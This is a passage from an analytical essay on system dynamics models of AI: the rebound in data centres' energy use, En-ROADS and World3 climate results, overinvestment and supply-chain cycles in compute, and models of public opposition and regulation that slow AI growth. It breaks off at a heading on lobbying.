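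The size of the rebound depends on which cost falls. To illustrate, suppose energy makes up 20 percent of the cost of computing, and a new chip halves the energy per calculation. The total cost falls by only 10 percent. If use rises in inverse proportion to cost, it rises by 11 percent, and electricity use falls by 44 percent instead of 50. Suppose instead that the new chip does twice as many calculations for the same price and the same power, which halves the whole cost per calculation. If each 1 percent cut in cost raises use by about 1.5 percent, use rises 2.8-fold and electricity use rises by 41 percent. The second kind of improvement is much more likely to raise electricity use, and most new generations of AI chips bring both kinds at once.

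DNV's simulation shows the same difference. When Özgün and colleagues changed the power that each die draws, AI's energy use changed in proportion, which implies almost no rebound. When they halved the calculations per die, which amounts to slower progress in chips, energy demand fell drastically in both markets, presumably because computing became so expensive that people used much less of it. Doubling the calculations per die hardly raised energy demand.

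The indirect rebound effect occurs when AI makes companies more productive and incomes rise across the economy, because people spend the extra money on goods, buildings and flights that also use energy. John Sterman of MIT illustrates this with electric cars, which can save an owner several thousand dollars a year. Executives asked what they would do with the savings often mention a family trip to Disney World, which may produce more emissions than the car avoids.

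### AI in En-ROADS

*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) sets out a framework that combines both rebounds with AI's own emissions and the emissions it might help to prevent. Sterman and colleagues then built the framework into En-ROADS. The July 2026 release made data centres a separate sector, but their energy use had already been counted under industry, so the expected warming did not change.

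The calculation multiplies four quantities:

data centres' electricity use = population × output per person × computing per unit of output × energy per unit of computing

Multiplying the result by the carbon emitted per unit of electricity gives emissions. Two reinforcing loops increase the third quantity. As people use more computing, they find new applications for it and gain experience that lowers its cost, and both lead them to use it more. Experience also lowers the fourth quantity, at a rate the user sets with a "progress ratio". Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* gives the example of a ratio of 0.8, which means that new equipment needs 20 percent less energy per calculation each time capacity doubles. Twice as much computing with 20 percent less energy per calculation still takes 60 percent more electricity. Learning alone would hold electricity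 use steady only if the ratio were 0.5.

Users control less of this than the interface might suggest, and most of what they set is the strength of a loop.

| Role in En-ROADS | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Set by the user | How strongly past use spreads computing through the economy; how strongly lower costs raise use; how fast infrastructure costs and energy per calculation fall with experience; AI's maximum boost to world output; the delay before that boost |
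| Computed by the model | Computing per unit of output; total computing capacity; energy per calculation; electricity use and emissions of data centres; electricity prices; warming |
| Fed in by default | Population; growth in output per person before climate damage or any boost from AI |
| Left out | AI capability as a separate quantity; chip supply; regional grids; harm from AI to world output |

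En-ROADS has no control for restricting AI. Climate Interactive suggests that users imitate restrictions by weakening the two growth loops and slowing the fall in costs. This reduces computing, but it represents a law, a shortage of grid connections and a loss of customer interest in the same way. DNV's model can represent the grid shortage directly, whereas En-ROADS adjusts the price of electricity until supply and demand match, so a local bottleneck never stops a project outright.

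In the En-ROADS baseline, data centres' electricity use rises from 810 TWh in 2026 to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, an average increase of under 3 percent a year. Their emissions rise from 0.4 to about 1.25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions per unit of electricity therefore fall by about 60 percent, although Climate Interactive describes the decline as slight. The 2026 electricity figure also looks too high, because reaching it from the IEA's 485 TWh would require a 67 percent increase in one year. Because the default settings draw partly on DNV's projections, agreement between En-ROADS and DNV is not independent confirmation.

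### AI's effect on warming

AI and data centres add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in En-ROADS, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). Without new climate policy, a fourfold drop in AI's energy use per calculation makes a negligible difference. MIT Sloan attributes this to the direct rebound, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more computing. But even with no rebound, the drop could save only about 0.075°C. The result is therefore weak evidence for a large rebound, and mostly reflects data centres' small share of the world's emissions.

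In En-ROADS, if AI eventually raises world output by 25 percent, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6°C above preindustrial levels. The extra 0.3°C is about three times AI's direct effect. Most of it comes from producing more goods and services, since this run assumes no new policy to cut emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) also concludes that AI makes warming worse.

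The 25 percent boost to output is an input, and its default value is zero. En-ROADS calculates how extra output would affect the climate, but not whether AI will produce it. Economists' estimates of the likely boost vary widely. Among those that Climate Interactive lists, one MIT study projects that AI will add only 0.7 percent to American output over ten years, while McKinsey projects $17.1 to $26.6 trillion a year worldwide. If warming rose in proportion to the boost, 0.7 percent more world output would add less than 0.01°C. The same growth would cause much less warming in a world with clean energy, and Sterman thinks that strong policies could still keep total warming below 2°C.

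Optimists expect AI to speed up that change by inventing better technology. Sterman tested one version of this argument by halving the modelled cost of new nuclear plants. As Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced renewables, and the climate hardly benefited. This is a reason to doubt that one cheap source of clean energy is enough. But Climate Interactive finds that a package of improvements, including better energy efficiency, cheaper clean power and less methane leakage, would cut warming significantly, though faster economic growth would cancel some of the gain.

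The timing is harder to dispute, because AI causes emissions now, while any inventions must still be tested, financed and built. Sterman and Turliuk call the emissions in the meantime a "carbon debt". Even if AI later prevents as many emissions as it has caused, the earlier warming will already have melted ice and raised sea levels. Turliuk's earlier thesis, *The Net Climate Impact of AI* (2025), proposed a score for individual AI projects that weighs immediate emissions against later savings.

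### Pollution and waste heat

Bhardwaj and colleagues did not model any effect of environmental damage on growth. En-ROADS does, because warming reduces economic output and the amount of computing depends on output. World3 has stronger feedbacks, from pollution to food and health, which made it attractive to Guliyeva and colleagues for studying computing.

One model adds AI to the 2004 version of World3 as a new source of pollution. A share of industrial output goes to AI, and each unit of that spending produces carbon emissions and electronic waste, in amounts that fall over time. Both are added to World3's stock of long-lived pollution.

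| Year | Increase in the pollution stock from adding AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9 percent |
| 2040 | 3.8 percent |
| 2060 | 21.7 percent |
| 2080 | 37.3 percent |
| 2100 | 45.4 percent |

Adding AI raises the peak by only 4 percent over the standard run, but the stock in 2100 is 45 percent larger. AI also delays the peak and slows the decline after it, so much of the difference in 2100 is a matter of timing, measured when both stocks are well below their peaks. For example, if two stocks shrink by 3 percent a year from the same level, but one starts shrinking ten years later, it will be about 36 percent larger once both are shrinking.

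The direction of the result was certain, since adding a source of pollution could hardly lower pollution. Guliyeva and colleagues left productivity, land use and resource depletion unchanged, and they describe the exercise as a proof of concept. They also added AI's pollution on top of World3's industrial pollution, which may count some pollution twice. The study shows that World3 can include AI, but not yet how much AI affects the model's results. They propose a separate AI sector with its own stocks of computing hardware and critical minerals, which would be a better test.

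Nachtrieb and Smith look much further ahead. If energy demand grows at a constant rate r, the time until it reaches a fixed limit is

t = k / r

where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present demand. For one such limit, they calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. That takes about 22,000 times as much energy as the world produces now, so k is about 10. At 3 percent growth a year, the limit is 333 years away. At 15 percent, the recent rate for data centres, it is 67 years away. As in the earlier oil example, doubling the limit adds only one doubling time, which is 4.6 years at the faster rate.

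The arithmetic is right, but the 67-year figure holds only if all the world's energy use grows as fast as data centres have. Data centres use only a tiny part of that energy, and their use alone, growing by 15 percent a year from the IEA's 485 TWh, would take about 106 years to reach the same limit. Nachtrieb and Smith also attribute 1.5 percent of the world's electricity to AI, but that is the share of all data centres, and AI accounts for only about a third of it.

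Their simulation also keeps both growth rates constant, at 2 percent a year for other energy use and 15 percent for AI. They discuss higher electricity prices, better efficiency and a shortage of human-written training data as reasons why AI might slow down, but none of these can change the growth rates in the simulation. In En-ROADS, by contrast, the spread of computing gradually slows as it reaches less suitable parts of the economy, and data centres' electricity use grows eightfold between 2026 and 2100. At a constant 15 percent a year, compounded continuously, it would grow about 66,000-fold over the same period.

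## Modelling construction delays and overinvestment

Limits on chips and power slow the construction of data centres. When a data centre takes years to build, the company has to choose its size long before it knows how many customers it will have. The shortage that justified the data centre may be over by the time it opens.

In the earlier example of overshoot, an operator that needed 150 units of compute ended up with 200, because it ordered the same 50 units twice during a two-year delay. Suppose demand in the whole invented AI industry jumps from 100 to 150 units, and firms follow the same rule. If building takes three years, they place the order three times and reach 250. (All numbers for this industry are still illustrative, and the example ignores retirements at first.)

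| Year (illustrative) | Two-year delay, visible gap only | Three-year delay, visible gap only | Two-year delay, counting orders under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 250 | 150 |

Firms that subtract capacity already on order from the gap order 50 units once, and capacity stops at 150 however long construction takes. Reacting more slowly also reduces the overshoot, as it did for the car dealer described earlier. With a two-year delay, firms that order half the visible gap each year peak at 162.5 units, but they take a year longer to meet demand.

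Large cloud companies know what they have on order, but they know much less about their rivals' orders, so they can still overbuild. If two companies each expect to win all 50 units of new demand, each orders 50 and total capacity rises from 100 to 200, even though both kept perfect track of their own construction. Equilibrium models can also produce overinvestment with fully rational investors, but a simple decision rule is enough.

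Forecast errors also cause overinvestment, and longer construction delays make them worse. Suppose demand has just grown by 50 percent and firms expect the same growth every year, but growth slows to 20 percent a year. They build 56 percent too much capacity with a two-year delay and 95 percent too much with a three-year delay. Counting the orders already under way does not prevent this, because the capacity target itself is too high.

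How long the excess lasts depends on what the firms have built. If demand stays at 150 and a fifth of the chips retire each year, capacity falls from 200 units to 150 in a little over a year, and the chip supplier gets no orders in that time. Buildings and power lines last for decades, so their excess remains until demand catches up, which takes about 13 months if demand grows by 30 percent a year and nearly six years if it grows by 5 percent.

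### Forrester's market growth model

Jay Forrester's 1968 market growth model also includes slow construction, but the typical failure in it is building too little. The model addresses why so few companies sustain rapid growth. Forrester had been advising young technology companies around Boston, as Morecroft's textbook recounts in *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*.

The model follows one company in a market with no upper limit. Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid (1999), in *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, set out its three loops. In the reinforcing loop, salespeople bring in orders, orders bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more salespeople. A balancing loop runs through the waiting time, which is roughly

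delivery delay = backlog of orders / orders delivered per month

In one balancing loop, orders that exceed capacity increase the backlog and the delivery delay, which makes the product harder to sell, and orders fall. In the other, a delivery delay above the company's goal creates pressure to expand, and new capacity arrives later.

Customers in the model respond to the wait and not to capacity, because they cannot know how much a factory can make. *Policy Structure and Formulations for Limits to Sales Growth*, another part of Morecroft's textbook, explains that this also lets them, for a while, order more than the factory can deliver. Suppose a cloud company can deliver 100 units of computing a month and receives orders for 120. After ten months the backlog has grown by 200 units, and customers wait two months longer than before. Some go elsewhere, orders fall to 100, and the backlog stops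 growing. Orders in the company's sales figures now exactly match capacity, although a fifth more customers would have bought if the service had been prompt.

A few slow years can make slow delivery seem normal to management and remove the pressure to add capacity, because the delivery-time goal in Forrester's model depends partly on the delays the company is used to. Membrillo and colleagues classify this pattern as "growth and underinvestment", another of the field's archetypes. They conclude that such a company should invest in capacity instead of pushing sales harder.

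Whether a supplier overbuilds depends largely on how customers respond to a long wait. They order less in Forrester's model, but in a chip shortage they may order more. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate To Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) shows this response with a mathematical model of retailers who place the same order with several suppliers. Suppose customers need 120 chips a month from a supplier that can make 100, and they order 180 to be safe. The supplier sees a shortfall of 80, when the real shortfall is 20. If it expands its capacity to 180, a third of that capacity will stand idle once customers drop the duplicate orders.

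Both responses can occur in the same industry. A start-up that cannot get computing from one cloud company can try another, but a cloud company that needs Nvidia's best chips has few alternatives and a strong reason to join the queue early. A modeller therefore needs a separate equation for each kind of customer. *Explaining Capacity Overshoot and Price War* (Langley, Paich and Sterman, 1998) found that companies in fast-growing markets frequently expand too fast and overshoot demand, so Forrester's cautious company is not the general case.

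In Forrester's model, the delivery delay also determines when firms cut capacity, which is unrealistic if managers look at idle machines instead. *Modelling Production Capacity Ramp-Downs*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a version in which long delays trigger expansion and low utilization triggers cuts. This change slightly dampens the oscillations in an unlimited market. In a shrinking market, slow cuts can leave firms with excess capacity for long periods.

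### Roman and Bertolotti's model of boom and bust

In *Toward a new AI winter?* (2025), Roman and Bertolotti study when heavy investment turns steady growth into booms and busts. The title refers to periods when funding for AI collapsed, as it did in the 1980s. The paper presents three models, and the third combines the first two.

One describes a network of ten technologies, each linked to about five related ones. For each technology, y is its performance, production or demand, and u is its market capacity, the ceiling that y can reach:

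change in y = ry(1 − y/u)

change in u = σ × (combined lead of the linked technologies over this one, when positive)

Each technology grows along an S-shaped curve at a speed set by r. The diffusion rate σ sets how fast its ceiling rises while related technologies are ahead of it. Better chips, for example, allow larger language models. In the simulations, fast growth with slow diffusion stalls sooner and at a lower level than slow growth with fast diffusion. Roman and Bertolotti compare the first case to private AI companies that guard their knowledge and the second to universities that share it.

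That comparison depends on a questionable assumption. Technologies that are level with one another do not raise one another's ceilings, so fast growth closes the gaps early and ends the expansion. In reality, chips and language models can improve at the same pace and still help each other. (The printed formula could also mean that ceilings keep rising between equals, but then growth would never level off, as it does in their simulations.)

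The next model leaves out the network and describes the supply x, the demand y and the investment z in a single market:

change in x = bz − dx

change in y = ry(1 − y/u₀) − αxy

change in z = αxy − cz

Investment adds to supply at the rate b, and supply decays at the rate d. Demand recovers towards a fixed ceiling u₀, and sales, αxy, reduce it, much as predators reduce their prey. Sales also attract new investment, which fades at the rate c. The equations contain no explicit construction delay, but investment is a stock, so money that came in during a boom keeps adding supply after sales have used up the demand, as the unfinished data centres do in the invented industry.

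The result depends on α, which Roman and Bertolotti call the investment allocation rate. If it is below

α₀ = cd/(bu₀)

supply dies out. With their values (b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05, u₀ = 100), α₀ is 0.001. Just above that level, the market settles into a steady state. For higher values of α, let w = α₀/α, which is the share of the ceiling that demand fills in the steady state. Their formula for the start of permanent cycles is equivalent to the condition

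(c + d)(c + d + rw)w < cd(1 − w)

With r = 0.01, this holds when w is below about 0.2, or α above about 0.0051, so the market starts to cycle when investment is strong enough to keep unmet demand below about a fifth of its ceiling.

Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the size of the market. An α of 0.003 gives a steady state when the ceiling is 100 but cycles when the ceiling is 200. A market can therefore become unstable by growing, even if investors' behaviour does not change.

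This probably explains much of what happens in the combined model, where each of the ten technologies has its own supply, demand and investment, and its ceiling rises with its neighbours' demand. With α and σ both at 0.001, demand overshoots, falls back and settles. Raising σ to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts that generally get larger, although α is only a fifth of the level at which a single market with a ceiling of 100 would start to cycle. With α at 0.001, a single market would start to cycle once its ceiling passed about 510. Networks dominated by a few highly connected technologies become unstable at lower values of α or σ, which Roman and Bertolotti take as a warning against letting a few platforms dominate AI.

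They call the irregular pattern chaotic because two runs whose starting demand differs by 0.01 drift apart exponentially. The estimated rate is 0.001 per time unit, so the difference doubles only about every 690 units. They also report that demand eventually collapses to zero, but the printed equations do not allow a permanent collapse. When demand is very low, investment and supply dwindle, and demand then grows again at the rate r. The reported collapse must be either a very long trough or an artefact of the numerical calculation. The distinction matters for AI because a long trough would end in recovery.

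### Cycles in NFT trading

Roman and Bertolotti compare their chaotic run with demand for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership traded on blockchains. They use the number of sales as a proxy for demand, drawing on 6.1 million sales between June 2017 and April 2021. Both curves show sharp, uneven booms and busts. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that investment or diffusion was high in the NFT market, which they think shares its underlying mechanisms with technologies that develop more slowly.

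The simulation matches the data only visually. The paper uses parameters chosen to illustrate typical behaviour, not calibrated to any real market, and reports no measure of fit. Many other processes produce irregular bursts of trading, including plain speculation on rising prices. The data end in April 2021, so they cannot show whether the market eventually collapsed as it does in the simulation. A more convincing test would be to fit the model to the first half of the data and check whether it predicts the second half better than a simpler model.

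Even a good fit to NFT data would be weak evidence about AI. People bought many NFTs to resell them, and anyone could create one in minutes, whereas compute takes years to build and customers use it up instead of trading it. Determining whether AI is heading for a bust would require measuring α and σ for AI, which nobody has done.

The baseline values also imply implausible timing. At the threshold, one cycle of the single-market model lasts about 450 time units. If a unit is three months, supply decays by about 18 percent a year, close to the invented industry's rate for chips, but a cycle takes 112 years. If a unit is a day, a cycle takes 15 months, but supply decays by 5 percent every day. The model therefore shows that overinvestment can cause cycles without any outside shock, but it does not predict when they would occur.

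Roman and Bertolotti's policy advice is not entirely consistent. They recommend slower investment, public research funding during downturns, and open standards that spread knowledge between technologies. But in the combined model, raising the diffusion rate turns a steady market into a chaotic one. They respond that open standards also make the network less dependent on a few hubs, which raises the threshold for chaos, but they do not calculate which effect is stronger.

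### Orders for AI chips

Jan Fransoo and co-authors combine two well-known mechanisms to study the chip supply chain in *Navigating supply chain dynamics for sustained AI growth*, a chapter of the 2026 book *AI in Supply Chains*. The first, the bullwhip effect, is the tendency of orders to swing more widely the further a supplier is from the final customer. The second, the pork cycle, is named after farmers who breed more pigs when prices are high and then all bring them to market at once, which lowers prices and makes farmers cut back again.

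A chip factory illustrates the bullwhip effect. Suppose it has 100 machines and replaces 10 a year. If demand for chips rises by 10 percent, the factory needs 10 extra machines, so its orders double to 20 that year. If demand then stays level, orders drop to 11 the next year. Something similar happened to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. According to Reuters' *ASML's lowered forecast suggests factory overcapacity, not chip doom* (2024), chipmakers had stocked up on its machines during the pandemic and learned to use them better. ASML then had to cut its sales forecast, although analysts saw no general slowdown in demand for chips.

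Allon's *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom* describes a simulation by Fransoo and co-authors. In it, orders for AI chips surge after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but factories cannot respond quickly. Customers see the shortage and order more. By the time deliveries catch up, orders are already falling, so orders and deliveries rise and fall at different times. The simulation produces three or four volatile years, followed by sustained growth after 2030. The chapter predicts overcapacity and unstable prices "for multiple years", and Allon places the first such periods around 2025.

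The chapter treats electricity as a second supply chain with its own delays. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a 2026 statement by Fransoo and other operations researchers, gives lead times for chips, chipmaking tools and the grid. Allon gives a lead time for data centres.

| What a company needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| AI chips | About 6 months |
| Tools to expand a chip factory | More than 12 months |
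| A large data centre | 12 to 24 months |
| A grid connection | 2 to 4 years |

Differences in delivery times can leave hardware idle while customers are still waiting. If a company's chips arrive after one year and its grid connection after four, the chips spend three years in storage. If they lose a fifth of their remaining value each year, they lose almost half their value before anyone switches them on. A company that expects this delay may cancel its chip orders, and the chipmaker's sales then drop suddenly for reasons unrelated to demand for AI.

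In a working paper on pig farming, Fransoo and others trace the length of the pork cycle to breeding delays. Allon similarly argues that in AI, strong demand may make the swings larger without changing their timing much. If so, rapid growth in AI use does not rule out a glut, and could even make one larger by encouraging factories to expand further.

However, later reports mostly describe shortages rather than the predicted glut. This does not refute the mechanism, because a bullwhip begins with a long shortage and swelling orders. But a forecast that fits both shortage and glut can be tested only if it includes dates, and the date in Allon's account seems to have been too early.

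### Has building run ahead of demand?

Spending alone cannot show whether companies are overinvesting, because it rises both in a healthy expansion and in the first half of an overshoot. Rand Technology's *The Story Everyone Is Watching, and the Story Almost Everyone Is Missing* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that the nine largest cloud companies will invest about $830 billion in 2026. Other signs are more informative, but each can mislead.

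| Sign | If demand is ahead | If building is ahead | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog of orders | Stays long as deliveries rise | Shrinks suddenly as customers cancel | Includes duplicate and precautionary orders |
| Share of chips in use | High | Low | Chips may be waiting for power |
| Rental price of the newest chips | Steady or rising | Falling | Long contracts delay the change |
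| Rental price of older chips | Falls as better chips appear | Falls faster | Some decline is normal |

The last row needs particular care because rents can fall even when every chip in the world is busy. If a new chip does twice as much computing for the same rent, the rent of the old one has to halve. *The AI Cost Stack* (Tunguz) cites Silicon Data's rental price indices for two generations of Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Comparing the two indices is more useful than following either alone. If both fell while powered machines stood idle, that would be strong evidence of a glut.

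The shortages are the best evidence that demand is real. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, they have spread to central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that coordinate a computer's work. Morgan Stanley estimates that AI agents, which carry out tasks, need one CPU for every graphics processor, compared with one for every twelve in chatbot-style systems. The CPU shortage seems to come from this new way of using AI, and hoarding of graphics processors would not explain it. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that memory makers SK Hynix and Micron expect their shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030, and Tunguz notes that gas turbines are sold out through 2029.

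Suppliers have also been cautious. The Economist finds that they are investing far less in new capacity than their largest customers are. The chip market's downturn in 2001 gives them reason to be careful. One leading manufacturer needed two years to bring its inventories back into line, a delay that Akkermans explains with a system dynamics model. Chipmakers may now be closer to Forrester's company, which built too little, than to the overbuilding firms in the first example.

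The suppliers' caution limits a glut only if customers can cancel their orders. Suppose suppliers in the invented industry can deliver at most 25 units a year, from the second year on. Firms still order enough to fill the visible gap, and by the third year capacity has reached the required 150 units, but another 75 are on order. If the firms have to accept them, capacity rises to 225, higher than with unlimited supply. If the firms can cancel, capacity stays at 150 and the suppliers bear the loss.

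Allon adds that the main buyers are rich enough to survive a few years of low returns, and that cloud companies can rent out spare machines. Both points make a wave of bankruptcies less likely, but not overbuilding, since a company that can afford idle data centres has less reason to avoid them. Allon also suggests that a handful of large companies may watch one another and hold back. But according to Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, in the H100 period they competed for graphics processors and stockpiled them so as not to fall behind.

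Today's surplus buildings, grid connections and power plants may be useful later, as fibre-optic cable from the 1990s was a decade later for streaming and cloud computing. This does not hold for chips, because they have shorter useful lives. If a fifth of them retire each year, only about a tenth remain after ten years.

The first argument that companies have built too much is that their investment is large compared with AI revenue. If the $830 billion of equipment and buildings wore out at the invented industry's 20 percent a year, one year's investment would lose $166 billion of its value annually. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The comparison is rough, because cloud companies have many other customers, spend some of the money on ordinary computing, and own buildings that last much longer than chips, but it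 shows that they are already counting on a lot of growth.

Storm, a critic of the build-out, argued that larger models were bringing sharply diminishing returns, so this growth would not come. That argument is now much weaker, because models have kept improving quickly and METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Storm's other objections concern the electricity grid, the construction industry and the shortage of skilled workers. These constraints would delay data centres, and delays make overshoot more likely.

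The timing of new supply is now the strongest reason to expect a glut. Tunguz points out that new transformer factories, memory plants and turbine production lines will start delivering in 2027 and 2028, and warns of overcapacity if software revenue does not keep pace with data centres that cost $20 billion per gigawatt. Elon Musk complains that chipmakers are expanding too slowly and plans a new chip factory called Terafab, a project Intel has joined. Each of these investments responds to a shortage visible today, as the second order of 50 units did in the invented industry.

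On balance, the evidence points to too little production capacity at present for memory, CPUs and power equipment. It is much less clear whether there are too few data centres as a whole, because a shortage of parts does not show that the finished sites will earn back their cost. The risk of a glut is greatest once the new factories open. It depends on how many of today's orders are duplicates, which suppliers cannot tell from their own order books.

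## Modelling public opposition and regulation

A company can have money, chips and a grid connection and still fail to build a data centre because residents object or a government forbids it. Bhardwaj and colleagues left public opposition and regulation out of their main diagram. Both are central to the AI Safety Camp model, in which harm caused by AI makes the public angry and that anger leads to laws that slow AI down.

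### How the AI Safety Camp model works

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a June 2026 forum post by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a simulation with three layers. The "reality" layer contains the technology and the market. The "perception" layer contains the harm AI does now and the harm people expect from it. In the "response" layer, activists, companies and worried citizens influence national and international regulation, which then limits growth in the "reality" layer.

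Four feedback loops connect the layers.

| Loop | How it works | Effect on AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Better AI provides better research tools and attracts investment, and both lead to better AI | Reinforcing |
| Safety | Better AI helps researchers learn to control AI, but they then have more powerful systems to control | Balances the growth in danger if control keeps up |
| Regulation | More capable AI causes more harm and is harder to control, so public grievance grows and governments restrict it | Balancing |
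| Lobbying | The economy comes to depend on AI, and the industry uses its wealth to oppose restrictions | Reinforcing |

The main finding of WillPetillo and colleagues is that the regulation loop has many steps between an advance in AI and a law, and that each step takes time and passes on only part of the pressure from the one before. Someone has to notice the harm, the public has to hear of it and care, politicians have to feel the pressure, and a legislature has to act. If, for illustration, there were five steps, and each took five months and passed on 80 percent of the pressure, only 33 percent of the original pressure would get through, after 25 months.

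They therefore look for ways to skip a step, speed one up or amplify the signal. Alarmed experts can warn a government directly, although defeatism among researchers and weak protection for whistleblowers make this less likely. People may react more strongly than an incident alone would justify, because they want to punish someone or infer that worse is coming. A politician may act before voters ask. If one of the five steps tripled the signal and the other four each still passed on 80 percent of it, the final response would be 23 percent stronger than the original signal.

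Some of this loss could come from the model's scales. Every variable runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying two such numbers never gives a result larger than either. If awareness is 0.6 and willingness to protest is 0.5, their product is 0.3, even if no evidence suggests that anger fades between awareness and protest. A user should check whether a step's equation allows any other result before accepting that the step loses force.

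The scales also average separate disasters into a steady "incident rate". This works if people respond in proportion to harm, but not if they respond only above a threshold. Suppose grievance fades by 30 percent a year and a parliament passes a law only when grievance exceeds 50. Harm that adds 10 a year never brings grievance above about 33, so no law passes. A disaster that adds 60 once every six years has the same average but triggers a law at once.

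Users can change the settings to match their own beliefs, and WillPetillo and colleagues chose the main ones with activists and policymakers in mind. But they have not yet systematically tested how much the results depend on those settings.

### A growing capacity and its limiter

To find out when regulation can stop growth at all, WillPetillo and colleagues built a much smaller model with two stocks, a capacity that feeds its own growth and a limiter that holds it back. They describe it in words and graphs. The following equations are a reconstruction that produces the behaviour they describe:

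C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = k(C − L)

C is AI capability, measured by an index that starts at 1 and has no maximum. L is the strength of the limits on it. A prime means change per year. The unregulated part of capability, C − L, drives further growth at rate a. It also alarms people, who add new limits at rate k.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap, G = C − L:

G′ = (a − k)G

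If k is smaller than a, the gap and capability both grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capability grows linearly. If k is larger, the gap closes and capability levels off. The table uses a = 0.5 and no limits at the start.

| Response rate k (illustrative) | Capability after 10 years | Eventual capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 23.4 | No limit |
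| 0.5 | 6.0 | No limit |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 2 |

WillPetillo and colleagues correctly emphasize that only the ratio of k to a determines the shape of the curve, while everything else changes its scale. But the scale may matter most. If AI became uncontrollable at a capability of 3, a k of 1 would prevent this and a k of 0.6 would not, although both curves level off.

Levelling off also requires limits that last. In these equations, nobody repeals a law, wins a court case against it or finds a way around it. If 5 percent of the limits lapsed each year, capability would no longer level off at 2 when k is 1. It would reach about 4 after twenty years and keep growing by about 4 percent a year. WillPetillo and colleagues describe one way a limit could lose its effect. Governments can restrict large data centres, but developers may learn to train a model across many small ones.

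### When the response comes late

The small model assumes that new limits appear as soon as the gap does. To add a delay, let P be the limits that governments add per year, and let P move gradually towards the level that the gap calls for:

G′ = aG − P

P′ = (kG − P)/T

T is the average delay in years. This is a first-order delay, in which some of the response comes quickly and some much later. Combining the two equations gives

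G″ + (1/T − a)G′ + ((k − a)/T)G = 0

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the gap back towards zero only if k is larger than a. The middle term acts as friction, and the swings die out only if it is positive, which requires T to be less than 1/a. With a at 0.5, the average delay has to be under two years.

| Average delay, with a = 0.5 and k = 1 (illustrative) | First peak in capability | Afterwards |
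|---|---|---|
| None | No peak | Capability approaches 2 from below |
| 1 year | 2.40, after 3.7 years | It settles at 2 |
| 2 years | 3.41, after 4.7 years | It swings around 2 indefinitely |
| 3 years | 4.84, after 5.9 years | The swings get larger |

A stronger response (a higher k) cannot compensate for a long delay, because k does not appear in the friction term. With a three-year delay, doubling k to 2 lowers the first peak from 4.84 to 2.38, which could be very valuable, but the swings still grow.

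Faster AI progress also leaves governments less time to act. If a doubled to 1, the longest workable delay would fall from two years to one, and k would also have to exceed 1. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) also argues, without equations, that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content.

This supports a suggestion from WillPetillo and colleagues that modest transparency laws, such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act, may matter because they let a government respond sooner to a future incident. Cutting the delay from three years to one and a half would turn growing swings into shrinking ones without stricter limits. It would achieve much less if k were below a, because capability would then keep growing however quickly governments responded.

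The two-year limit depends on simplifications, however. In the three-year case, the equations eventually give a negative capability, which is meaningless. If capability can instead stall but never fall, because developers do not forget how to build a system, it rises in steps. It stops at 4.84 as new limits take effect, then grows again when legislators relax them because the problem seems solved. The steps get smaller, and capability levels off at about 18. If legislators never relax the limits, it stays at 4.84. In both versions, a late response eventually stops growth, but at a much higher level than the 2 that a prompt response would achieve.

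If every response arrives exactly T years after its cause, as it might when a legislature meets on a fixed schedule, the longest workable delay is about 1.2 years instead of two. Doubling k then lowers this limit further, to about eight months, because governments react strongly to a situation that no longer exists.

### Shocks and public trust

The small model also keeps a, k and T constant, so a disaster can change the size of the gap but not how governments respond to it. A more elaborate model of public opinion has the same limitation. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models trust in public agencies that use AI to make decisions, and the controversies these decisions cause. Each person's trust depends on other people's trust, the person's own initial view and current controversies. The level of controversy depends on past trust and past controversies,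 whose influence fades over time.

Whether trust recovers from a scandal depends on the strength of these links, not on how much trust there was before. Suppose that 70 percent of the memory of past controversy persists from one period to the next, and that each unit of controversy sets off another 0.2 units. If we ignore the effect of trust, the scandal shrinks by 10 percent each period. If each unit sets off 0.4 units instead, it grows by 10 percent. A scandal can therefore grow in a population that started with high trust and fade in one that started with low trust.

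Lai and colleagues make the debatable assumption that higher trust makes controversies more intense, reasoning that people react most strongly when a system they thought nearly perfect fails. They call this a modelling choice and do not estimate it from data. In the AI Safety Camp model, by contrast, grievance comes from the harm itself.

A disaster might change the links as well. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) suggests that one prominent failure may set off a cascade of regulation. To represent that, a modeller would have to let k rise or T fall after a large incident, because a model with fixed values would treat the first AI disaster the same way as the tenth. The modeller might also let the values drift back as people forget.

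### Lobbying

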